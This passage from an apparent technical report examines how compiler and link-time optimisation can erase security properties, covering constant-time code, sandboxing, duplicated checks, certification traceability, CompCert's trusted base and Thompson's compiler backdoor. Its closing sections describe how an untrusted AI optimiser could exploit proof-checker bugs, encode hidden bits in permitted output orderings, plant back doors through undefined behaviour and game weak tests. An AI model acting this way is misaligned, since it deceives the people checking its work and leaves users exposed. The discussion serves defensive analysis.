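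The compiler may change the list, as long as the change does not depend on the secret. One way to prove this for a pass is to find a function $g$ such that

$$L(F,p,h)=g\bigl(p,\,L(S,p,h)\bigr)\quad\text{for every }p\text{ and }h.$$

If a function $g$ maps the source's list to the output's list, two secrets that give the same list in the source also give the same list in the output. For inlining, $g$ deletes the entries for the call and the return. No such function exists for a pass that turns a mask into a branch, because the source produces the same list for both values of the bit, but the output produces a different list for each.

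Barthe and colleagues extended CompCert with a proof that it preserves constant timing. Jasmin, a language for fast cryptographic code, has a compiler that is also designed to preserve it. Geimer and Maurice note that such compilers support fewer processors than GCC and LLVM and produce slower code, and that developers would have to rewrite much of a library to use a dedicated language.

The guarantee also depends on what the list includes. Division can take longer for some numbers than for others, and compilers' handling of division by a constant led to exploitable flaws in the encryption schemes Kyber and HQC. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) treats the numbers in every division as something an attacker can learn, so the proof fails if a program divides secret numbers.

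### Compiler settings and checks of the final program

Teams can keep an ordinary compiler and turn off the passes that introduce leaks. In Geimer and Maurice's benchmark, disabling three optimisations in LLVM 18 or three in GCC 13 removed every leak that the compiler had introduced into constant-time source. The average slowdown was 3.3% for BearSSL with LLVM and less than 1.2% for the other combinations they tested. Geimer and Maurice do not consider these slowdowns significant because results varied so much between functions. Other passes could still cause leaks that did not appear in the benchmark.

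Broader protection slows programs down more. Xu and colleagues tested compiler settings against all the types of bug they could reproduce. For GCC, the smallest set of options that prevented every preventable bug dealt with 61% of the cases and made programs 24% slower. Turning off all optimisation dealt with 68% but made programs take about three times as long. For Clang, the corresponding figures were 48% with an 8% slowdown, and 80% with programs taking 2.7 times as long.

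*Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (Alexandre, 2025) proposes building the protection into the compiler. Geimer and Maurice report that an earlier attempt to do this in LLVM lapsed, and that compiler developers have little incentive to give up speed for such protection.

The finished program is the right place to check timing, whatever the compiler. *DALC-CT* (2026) notes that a property that holds in the source may no longer hold after compilation. *FreeSBee* (2026) notes that analysing the machine code means the compiler cannot add a leak afterwards. Its own tests combine measurements with a tool that compares a program's best and worst possible running times.

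Such checks become harder as the program grows. Gerlach and colleagues combined quick timing tests with *symbolic execution*, which explores all paths through a program and can prove that none of them leaks. The number of paths grows so fast with the number of branches that many of these proofs ran out of time. A large fused artifact would therefore be hard to check this way. If only a few small modules in the source handle secrets, a team can compile those separately with a constant-time compiler and keep the optimiser from merging them with the rest. This adds the overhead of a few extra calls.

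## Separation, redundancy and traceability lost in fusion

Keeping some modules out of the merge can protect secrets, stop a fault in one module from spreading, and keep two copies of a calculation apart. It also helps people find the source of a piece of machine code. An equivalence proof does not cover these benefits, because it compares runs in which the hardware works and no attacker has taken over a module.

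### Containing a crash or an intrusion

Suppose a malformed message makes the patient program's device-reading module write past the end of its buffer. If that module runs as a separate *process*, with memory that other processes cannot access, an intruder who exploits the bug controls only that module. In a fused program, the same intruder can read every patient's data or change the mean. But modules that a linker joins into one ordinary C program already share memory, so fusion loses this containment only if the source kept them in separate processes or sandboxes.

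Splitting a program into separate processes slows it down because the operating system has to switch between them. In *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation*, Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues (1993) considered this too slow for closely connected modules. They proposed leaving the modules in one process and rewriting the machine code of any untrusted module so that it can reach only its own region of memory.

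Yedidia and Garfinkel (2025), in *Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI)*, describe a current version for LLVM. Each sandbox has a region of 4 GiB, or $2^{32}$ bytes, starting at some address $s$. Before the module uses an address $a$, added instructions replace it with

$$s+(a \bmod 2^{32}),$$

which is inside the region whatever $a$ was. A stray write can still damage the module's own data, but nothing else.

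The table gives their measurements. WebAssembly, a portable program format that browsers can run, is a sandbox at the level of the language.

| Boundary | Cost of crossing it | Slowdown of the code inside |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary call) | 2 cycles, 0.7 nanoseconds | None |
| LFI sandbox | 74 cycles, 23 nanoseconds | About 7% |
| WebAssembly sandbox | Roughly a thousandth of a process switch | 37.5% |
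| Separate process | 15,770 cycles, 6.8 microseconds per switch | None |

Any of these methods would be fast enough for the patient program's four calls. If the program called a module once per reading, a million ordinary calls would take 0.7 milliseconds and a million LFI calls 23 milliseconds. A million calls between separate processes would take about 13.6 seconds, because each call requires a switch to the other process and another back.

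Special hardware can also isolate modules, but published performance figures need careful reading. Arm's memory tagging lets a processor block an access when a pointer's tag does not match the memory's tag. An earlier study reported that sandboxed programs ran up to 1.34 times faster with it. *ARM MTE Performance in Practice (Extended Version)* (2026) traced that result to bugs in the earlier implementation and measured slowdowns of up to 3.65 times. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) reported better results with Arm's confidential-computing hardware, which isolated parts of cryptographic libraries with an overhead of 0.3% to 5.1%.

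*Enabling Security on the Edge* (2025) used CHERI, in which every pointer carries limits that the processor enforces, to isolate a network stack. Each call took about 125 nanoseconds longer. When two parts of the program competed for a lock, the delay rose to about 19,000 nanoseconds, but the system still reached the hardware's full bandwidth.

A contained module can still return wrong output. A compromised device reader, for example, can report false but plausible readings. RLBox, the tool Firefox uses for its sandboxes, therefore marks all data from a sandbox as tainted, and the compiler rejects any code that uses that data without checking it first.

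### Calculating the same thing twice

A stray particle can flip a bit in a processor, and an attacker who has the device in hand can cause errors with a laser or an electromagnetic pulse. One defence is to calculate a value twice and compare the results:

```c
int m1 = mean(v, n);
int m2 = mean(v, n);
if (m1 != m2)
    alarm();
report(m1);
```

For the clipped readings 200, 1000 and 600, both calls return 600. If a flipped bit turns the first result into 88, the program raises the alarm.

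As with the wipe, an ordinary compiler has to keep both calls if `mean` is in another file, but a link-time optimiser can work out from the function's body that the results must be equal. *Common-subexpression elimination*, which reuses a result instead of calculating it again, then replaces the second call with `m1`. The test becomes `m1 != m1`, which is never true, so the optimiser deletes it along with the alarm:

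```c
report(mean(v, n));
```

A checker should accept this version, since variables in C's semantics do not change by themselves.

Vu and colleagues describe a similar problem in a function that compares two strings, as a PIN check might. An attacker who makes its loop stop early could get a match after the function has compared only the first few characters. To detect this, the programmer keeps a second counter and a second copy of the length, and checks after the loop that the second counter reached the end. The compiler can prove that the two counters are always equal, so it removes the check. *Secure Optimization Through Opaque Observations* (2021) explains that attackers choose loops because a fault in the loop that copies memory while a device starts up can let them run their own code.

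Programmers sometimes turn off optimisation to keep such defences. Opaque annotations make this unnecessary. Vu and colleagues tested them on nine security benchmarks, which also covered wiping and constant-time code. The protected programs ran 1.2 to 12.6 times as fast as unoptimised ones, and the researchers inspected the machine code by hand to confirm that the protections were still there.

A defence that survives compilation may still not work. Researchers have proved that one scheme, which duplicates each instruction or replaces it with an equivalent sequence, protects against any single skipped instruction. According to *Detecting Fault Injection Attacks with Runtime Verification* (2019), duplication at least doubles the overhead and requires a dedicated compiler. *ARMORY* (2021), which uses 24 fault models in its own tests, points out that developers usually test a defence only against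 the kind of fault it targets, so its effect on other kinds is often unknown.

*Experimental evaluation of two software countermeasures against fault attacks* (2014) reports physical experiments that disturbed a chip at many different moments while it loaded a number from memory. A duplicated load was vulnerable at more moments than a single load, unless every instruction was forced into its 32-bit form. The assembler normally chooses between the short and long forms, and an equivalence proof does not distinguish them, so only tests on the finished artifact could have revealed the problem.

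Isolation does not replace redundancy. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (2026) notes that CHERI's guarantees cover memory errors in software and do not inherently protect against injected faults.

### Tracing machine code back to its module

Aviation has the most developed rules on this. *Software Aspects of Certification* (2013), a proposed memorandum from the European aviation regulator EASA, describes the aircraft software standard DO-178C as an acceptable means of compliance. At Level A of the standard, which covers software whose failure could be catastrophic, developers must show that their tests exercise the program's whole structure, including that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome.

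Developers may measure this on the source code. But Rapita Systems, which sells verification tools, quotes a further requirement for Level A. If "a compiler, linker, or other means" adds code that is not directly traceable to the source, developers must verify that code too. A typical example is an array bounds check that the compiler inserts. LDRA's *Object Code Verification and Objective A7-9* compares this wording with that of the older DO-178B, which mentioned only the compiler. The newer wording would cover code that a link-time optimiser adds. The rule does not prohibit optimisation, but it can add a lot of work.

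Weiss and Schulz (2026), in *Object-to-Source Mapping under Optimization*, give an example of what optimisation does to the evidence:

```c
if ((a == 0) && (b == 0))
    act();
```

Without optimisation, Clang produces one branch for each condition. At its highest standard optimisation level, it combines `a` and `b` with a bitwise OR and branches once, on whether the result is zero. Two tests, one with both variables at 0 and another with `a` at 1 and `b` at 0, send that single branch both ways without showing that `b` matters. GCC's coverage tool reported two condition outcomes for the optimised version instead of four, and did not warn that the number had fallen. Weiss and Schulz work for a company that sells tracing tools and have a related patent application, but they published the code and commands needed to repeat the test.

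Developers can establish traceability by studying the compiler once. AdaCore's *Source Code to Object Code Traceability Study* analyses the code that one version of one compiler generates, so that developers can identify and verify any untraceable code. A catalogue of language constructs is less useful if the compiler translates them differently in combination. In a GCC mailing-list thread, *source code to object code tracetability*, a developer asked whether consecutive statements needed their own entries in such a catalogue. A respondent warned that at optimisation level O2 some constructs disappear because nothing uses their results. Fusion adds combinations that cross modules, so a team would probably have to study each product separately.

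### Debugging and repairing fused code

Investigators and maintainers rely on *debugging information*, the closest thing in ordinary compilers to the mapping that Parnas wanted. It records which source line each instruction came from and where the program keeps each variable. Stinnett and Kell (2024), in *Accurate Coverage Metrics for Compiler-Generated Debugging Information*, explain that it can also describe a variable whose value is no longer stored. If a program sets `b = x + 2` and then reuses the storage for `x`, a debugger can still recover `x` as `b - 2`, but only while `b` is still available.

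In practice the debugging record is incomplete. Stinnett and Kell compiled Git with Clang 15 and GCC 13 and found that any level of optimisation significantly reduced the share of source lines on which a debugger could show a variable's value. The standard format for debugging information also cannot represent branches that the compiler removed. Part of the loss is avoidable, since *Where Did My Variable Go?* (2022) found cases where a compiler defect, not the optimisation itself, made a variable disappear.

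If there is no debugging information, an investigator can use a *decompiler*, which reconstructs source-like code from the machine code. *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (2026) found decompiler output most readable for unoptimised programs and least readable at the highest optimisation level. *DebugHarness* (2026), which describes an AI agent that repairs vulnerabilities with the help of a debugger, warns that inlining and reordering in optimised programs can lead the agent to the wrong cause or a failed patch.

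Repairs also affect more of the fused code than of the source. Suppose the clinic raises the patient program's upper limit from 1000 to 1500. That changes one number in the clipping module, but a 32-bit sum is now safe from overflow for only 1,431,655 readings instead of 2,147,483, and any fused code that relied on the old limit needs a new justification. Even a repair that changes no interface can affect other modules. Lengthening a function from 99 instructions to 101 takes it over ThinLTO's default import limit and may change the code of every module that calls it.

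How much work a software change causes after fusion depends on the verification method. A team with a verified compiler only has to run it again. A translation validator has to recheck every function that changed, and people who test or certify the machine code have to repeat that work. EASA's memorandum retains guidance on change-impact analysis, which classifies software changes as major or minor. After fusion, it is harder to argue that a one-line repair is minor.

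### What attackers lose

Fusion also removes code that an attacker could use. Someone who has taken control of a program can jump to a function it never calls, such as `foo2` in the LLVM example, but only if the function is still there. Merging two modules that used to exchange messages over a network also removes a connection that outsiders might have reached.

This advantage is smaller than it appears. A faithful optimiser can delete code only if no input can make the program use it. The feature behind the Heartbleed flaw responded to messages from the network, so the optimiser would have had to keep it. Somebody has to decide that such a feature is unnecessary and remove it from the source. A team can also strip unused code from each sandbox separately and keep the boundaries between them.

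### Fusing inside chosen boundaries

Since 2021, Firefox has used WebAssembly to sandbox libraries for tasks such as font rendering, decompression and spell checking. The compiler can optimise freely within a library but cannot merge it with the rest of the browser.

LFI makes this separation explicit. LLVM adds the address checks at the very end of compilation, so the optimiser can first fuse everything inside a sandbox. A verifier of about 400 lines then examines the finished file. *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System* (2025) proves that programs the verifier accepts never read or write outside their region. The verifier's check is much easier than proving equivalence because it doesn't need the source program. A faster setting blocks writes outside the region but allows reads. It slows code on Arm processors by 1.6% instead of 6.9%, and it suits modules that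 might corrupt data but have no way to leak it.

The best boundaries to keep are those that protect a lot and that the program seldom crosses. In the patient program, the device-reading module handles outside data, which makes it an attacker's most likely way in, and the program calls it only once. The clipping and averaging modules exchange a million values and need the same privileges. A sensible design would put the device reader in a sandbox and fuse the other two. Because LFI keeps everything in one address space, the fused loop can read the sandbox's buffer without making another copy. Clipping already limits each reading to the permitted range, but the main program must also check the number of readings, since a false count could make the loop read past the end of the buffer.

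A separate process can be the better choice for long calls, because it does not slow down the code running inside it. By Yedidia and Garfinkel's figures, two process switches take as much time as LFI's 7% slowdown adds to a call of about 0.2 milliseconds. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different tests and leave out the process's additional memory.

Redundant calculations need protection from the optimiser, but they don't need memory isolation from each other. A team can compile the two copies separately and exclude them from link-time optimisation, or protect them with annotations. It can also add the defence after optimisation, as *Rewrite to Reinforce* (2020) does by modifying the finished binary. The team should then run the equivalence check on the modified binary, because an error in the added code could change the program's results.

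Expected repairs are another reason to keep a boundary. If the device's message format changes every year, the team can ship the module that handles it as a separate file behind a fixed interface. Replacing that module leaves the rest of the artifact unchanged byte for byte, and earlier checks of the rest remain valid as long as the new module meets the same guarantees.

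## Errors and tampering outside the proof

The case for auditing one program and shipping another depends on the conclusion $B(F,x)\subseteq A(x)$, which means that the product does only what the auditors would accept. This conclusion is about mathematical models, and it holds for a real machine only if the source is well defined on every input that can occur, the formal semantics matches both the language and the processor, and the theorem means what its readers think. The parser, assembler, linker, libraries and proof checker also have to work. *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of verified software, divides the trusted base into formal models, components without a model (such as the linker), and the tools that check the proofs. Any of these can be wrong by accident or through an attacker's tampering.

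### How a compiler deletes an overflow check

C programmers often guard against overflow like this:

```c
void process(int offset) {
    if (offset + 10 < offset)
        abort();
    /* code that relies on offset + 10 */
}
```

On most processors, a sum that is too large for a 4-byte signed integer wraps round to a negative number. If `offset` is 2,147,483,640, adding 10 gives −2,147,483,646, which is less than `offset`, so the unoptimised program stops.

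*Detecting Compiler-Introduced Security Bugs via IR Mutation and Coverage-Guided Fuzzing* (Oh and Kim, 2026) explains how an optimiser removes this protection. If the addition does not overflow, `offset + 10` is greater than `offset` and the test is false. If it does overflow, C places no requirements on the program, so the compiler may treat the test as false in that case too. It therefore replaces the test with `false` and deletes the call to `abort`, which the program can no longer reach.

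A proof of refinement does not prevent this. For any offset above 2,147,483,637, $B(S,x)$ already contains every behaviour, so the program without the check refines the source. The programmer should have written `offset > INT_MAX - 10`, where `INT_MAX` is the largest value an `int` can hold, because that test never overflows.

Compilers delete pointer checks by similar reasoning. A null pointer points to no object, and reading through one is undefined behavior. If a program reads through a pointer and only then tests whether it is null, the compiler may delete the test. Xu and colleagues cite an attack at the Tianfu Cup 2020, a hacking contest, that exploited a deleted null check to escape the Chrome browser's sandbox. They also cite a study by Wang and colleagues that found 160 compiler-introduced bugs in widely deployed systems.

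Auditors would struggle to rule out all undefined behaviour in C code, since the C standard has more than 200 rules on it. An AI that writes the modular source in Lean, where integer arithmetic always has a defined result, would spare them most of this work.

Oh and Kim built a tool, CISBFuzz, to look for checks that LLVM 18 deletes. It makes small random changes to a program in LLVM's intermediate representation, compiles the result with and without optimisation, and looks for differences in behaviour. It made 340 variants of 34 programs with security-sensitive code and discarded 110 that failed even without optimisation. Testing the remaining 230 revealed 23 bugs, four of which appeared only after the tool had searched for an input that triggered them.

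LLVM's developers closed all 23 reports. They considered the deletions intended and held programmers responsible for avoiding undefined behaviour. The number of bugs is also a poor measure of how often ordinary programs lose their checks. In the case Oh and Kim describe in detail, CISBFuzz itself had put an undefined value into the check, and a compiler might never generate such code from C.

However, an AI that edits the intermediate representation directly might generate code with undefined behavior. A validator that started from the AI's version would then accept the missing check, because that version's behavior is already undefined, so the comparison has to start from the source that people audited.

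### Why merging modules removes more checks

A check and the code that makes it look redundant are often in different modules. Suppose the patient program has these two functions:

```c
/* first.c */
int first(const int *buf) { return buf[0]; }

/* clip.c */
void clip(const int *buf, int *out, int n) {
    if (buf == NULL)
        abort();
    /* clip the readings */
}
```

An ordinary compiler has to keep the test in `clip`, since any caller might pass a null pointer. If the program calls `first` and then `clip` on the same buffer, a link-time optimiser can inline both functions. The read from `first` then comes before the test from `clip`, so the optimiser may infer that `buf` is not null and delete the test.

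On most computers, reading through a null pointer would crash the program anyway. But if nothing uses the value that `first` returns, the optimiser can delete the read as well, and some embedded processors allow reads from address zero. In either case, the program continues with a null pointer. D'Silva and colleagues note that inlining often enables other optimisations, so the effect is not limited to null checks. The auditors could catch this example by comparing interfaces, because `first` requires a valid buffer and no module guarantees one.

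Access to more code can also correct an optimiser's wrong assumption. Xu and colleagues describe a program that called an error function if a divisor was zero, and otherwise divided by it. GCC assumed that the error function would return. On one type of processor, it moved the division ahead of the test, so the program crashed on a zero that the test should have caught. The error function never actually returned, and an optimiser with access to its body might have detected this.

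### The trusted base of CompCert

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, looked for everything that could make CompCert generate wrong code despite its proof. They also examined two extended versions, one of which they had helped develop. None of the problems they found were in the verified parts. Most were in the final step, which expands and prints assembly instructions. Two bugs were in the front end, and a few subtle ones were in the processor models.

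| Part | What users have to trust | Documented fault |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | It gives C text the meaning that the standard requires | An array had 3 elements instead of 4, because the compiler measured the wrong one of two variables with the same name |
| Expansion into processor instructions | Each expansion does what the proof assumes | On four processor families, a wrong test for shared registers led to incorrect code for copying memory |
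| Printing of instructions | The printed text matches the chosen instruction | One extended version printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result |
| Memory allocation | Requests for memory always succeed | None known |
| Translation of the compiler from Rocq to OCaml | The OCaml program does what the Rocq definitions specify | None known to cause wrong code |
| Proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs | About one critical bug a year in Rocq, none known to have affected CompCert |

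A model of a processor can be wrong even if every proof about it is valid. The KVX processor has an instruction that reads memory but returns 0 if the address is invalid, and one extended version of CompCert modelled it that way. CompCert treats an address just past the end of a block as invalid, but the processor checks only whole pages, so the real instruction could return whatever was stored there. An optimisation that relied on the 0 could have had a valid proof and still produced wrong results. The developers have since changed the model to treat the result as undefined.

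Some errors cause no harm until somebody adds a new optimisation. On several processors, CompCert's specification omitted registers that certain expanded instructions overwrite. No existing pass kept lasting data in those registers, but Monniaux and Boulmé point out that a new pass could have done so and still had a complete correctness proof. This risk grows if AI agents keep adding passes, as they did in CompCert4Lean.

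Monniaux and Boulmé recommend systematically testing the printing and expansion code and checking CompCert's assembly model against real platforms. They consider this more urgent than further work on the translation to OCaml, which academic researchers tend to favour. Users can also stay within the proved parts of CompCert, as does the nuclear safety software described in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), which strictly avoids the unproved extensions. The assembler and linker are still outside the proof, but for some processors a commercial tool, Valex, compares CompCert's output with the binary.

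### Faults at the edges of verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data on several computers and had machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, but none in the protocols that coordinate the computers, although such protocols are notoriously hard to implement and the researchers spent more than eight months looking for bugs in them.

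| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot of the data before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
| Specifications | 2 | A check in a Chapar client tested a condition that was always true at that point |
| Verification tools | 3 | An operating-system signal could lead IronFleet's tools to accept an incorrect program |

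Of the 11 bugs in the connecting code, eight were in Verdi and three in Chapar. IronFleet had none, and it had the fewest unverified components. Five of the bugs involved communication, three involved disk operations and three involved resource limits. One of the resource bugs was in code generated from a verified function, but the proof did not cover memory use. The code ran out of stack memory and crashed when another server was more than 500,000 requests behind.

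The other specification bug is the most relevant to fusion. IronFleet's code executed each request exactly once, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they knew of the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution. An AI optimiser required to satisfy only this specification could have removed the same feature to save time.

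Three prototypes are a small sample, and Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere. Still, the faulty interfaces typically had only a few hundred lines, which makes thorough testing practical. The researchers' toolkit for such testing detected 13 of the 16 bugs. In the patient program, a team would run these tests on the module that fetches the readings.

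### Thompson's compromised compiler

Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 Turing Award lecture, described a deliberate attack that leaves no trace in any source code. An attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Add code to a C compiler that recognises the source of the Unix login program and compiles it so that it also accepts a password the attacker knows.
2. Add code that recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions into the compiled result.
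3. Compile the altered compiler and install the resulting binary.
4. Restore the compiler's original source.

Anyone who compiles the clean source now has to use the altered binary, which puts both additions back. Neither addition appears in the source of the login program or the compiler. Thompson observed that an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode could be used for the same attack, and that attacks at lower levels would be harder to detect.

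According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes that cites online discussions, Thompson carried out the attack internally. A colleague noticed it because a bug made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

A verified compiler is also vulnerable. CompCert's proof is about definitions in Rocq, but an ordinary OCaml compiler produces the program that people run. If that compiler were compromised, it could produce a compromised CompCert, and the proof would still be valid.

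### Comparing compilers and builds

David Wheeler's doctoral dissertation (2009) develops a reply called *diverse double-compiling*. Let $s$ be the source of a compiler, $A$ the suspect binary that supposedly came from it, and $T$ a compiler from unrelated developers. Write $A(s)$ for the file that $A$ produces when it compiles $s$. The tester computes

$$X_1=T(s),\qquad X_2=X_1(s),$$

and compares $X_2$ with $A(s)$.

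The machine code of $X_1$ differs from that of $A$ because $T$ generates code differently. But if $T$ compiles $s$ correctly, $X_1$ does what $s$ specifies, so it should compile any program exactly as an untampered $A$ would. $X_2$ and $A(s)$ should therefore be identical, byte for byte, unless $A$ adds a back door, which would be in $A(s)$ but not in $X_2$.

A match rules out hidden additions to $A(s)$ unless $T$ makes the same ones, but $s$ itself may still contain visible malicious code. The method also requires compilers that produce the same output from the same source, since even a differing timestamp in the output would cause a false alarm.

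With *reproducible builds*, several people compile the same source with the same tools and check that they get identical files. This exposes tampering on one person's machine, but it would miss Thompson's attack if everyone used his compiler, because they would all get the same altered file.

An AI optimiser makes reproduction harder because it may write a different program each time. A team can avoid this problem by publishing the AI's optimised program and proof along with the audited source. Others then need to repeat only the proof check and the final compilation.

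An independent checker that compares the final machine code with the source removes the need to trust the compiler. A login program with a back door that accepts an extra password does not refine its source, so a check like the one for seL4 should reject it. But somebody has to compile the checker, and a compromised compiler could make it accept the back door. Two checkers from different developers, compiled with different compilers, would force an attacker to compromise both checkers. A compromised processor could still defeat all these methods.

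### What an untrusted optimiser could still do

Monniaux and Boulmé think it very unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally trigger a bug in the proof checker and not notice the false result. They assume that nobody would exploit such a bug deliberately, but a capable AI optimiser might, either because it has its own aims or because its training rewards whatever the checker accepts. AI systems have already learned to exploit weak tests of speed and correctness.

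An optimiser can choose among the results that the specification permits. If Parnas's relaxed interface allows ten rotations in any order, there are $10!=3{,}628{,}800$ permitted orders. The choice of order can therefore carry $\log_2(10!)\approx 21.8$ bits of information to anyone who can see it and knows the encoding, even though every output is correct.

Undefined behaviour gives an untrusted optimiser much more room to tamper. Suppose the auditors forget to limit the number of readings, so that three million of them can overflow the sum. An ordinary compiler would probably produce a program that reports a wrong mean, but an untrusted optimiser could make the program do anything on that input. It could add a back door that discloses the readings, for example, and a sound refinement checker would accept the program.

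Even if the source permits only one result for each input, the optimiser still influences effects that the semantics leaves out. For example, it could make the running time depend on a secret.

It could also exploit a fault in the checker. A bug in Rocq, since fixed, let users prove a false statement by defining a type with more than 255 constructors, the alternative forms a value can take. An AI that submits thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes might find such a fault by trial and error, without intending to deceive. Faults in the scripts and libraries around the small core that checks proofs can also let a wrong program through. None of the experiments described so far tested an optimiser trying to deceive its checker, so the size of this risk is unknown.

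### What it costs to restrict the optimiser

Narrowing the specification removes some of the compiler's permitted choices. For instance, compiler options can define signed overflow as wrapping round. Xu and colleagues tested sets of options meant to prevent all bugs from undefined behaviour, and measured the slowdown against the highest standard optimisation level. GCC's options handled 53% of the cases they could reproduce and made programs 17.7% slower. Clang's handled 55% and made programs 7.2% slower, but Clang handled 27% without these options, mostly by issuing warnings.

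Some narrowing has almost no effect on performance. For example, limiting the number of readings adds one comparison to the patient program. Requiring numerical code to produce bit-identical results can slow it far more, because this rules out fusions such as the running softmax.

A team could also let the AI choose only from a fixed list of simple transformations that a trusted tool carries out, so that the AI writes no code of its own. With 20 yes-or-no choices, it can choose among at most about a million programs, all built from steps that people have examined. But it can no longer invent a better algorithm, as the agent did for increasing subsequences in Lean. The gap in speed between CompCert's code and GCC's gives some idea of how much speed a team would lose by relying on a limited set of passes.

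Adding a second independent checker doesn't slow down an accepted program, but the team loses every optimisation that either checker cannot verify. In Liao and colleagues' test of loop-free transformations, requiring proofs from both Trivet and Alive2 would have ruled out ten of the 30 valid ones, although half of the set was deliberately hard for a solver.

If two checkers must both accept a program, a wrong one gets through only when both fail on it. If each accepted one in a thousand wrong programs, and their errors were independent, both would accept only one in a million. The real benefit is probably smaller, because a hostile optimiser would search for programs that fool both, and two checkers that use the same definition of C share any mistake in it. The second checker therefore needs its own model of the language and the processor, as well as its own code.
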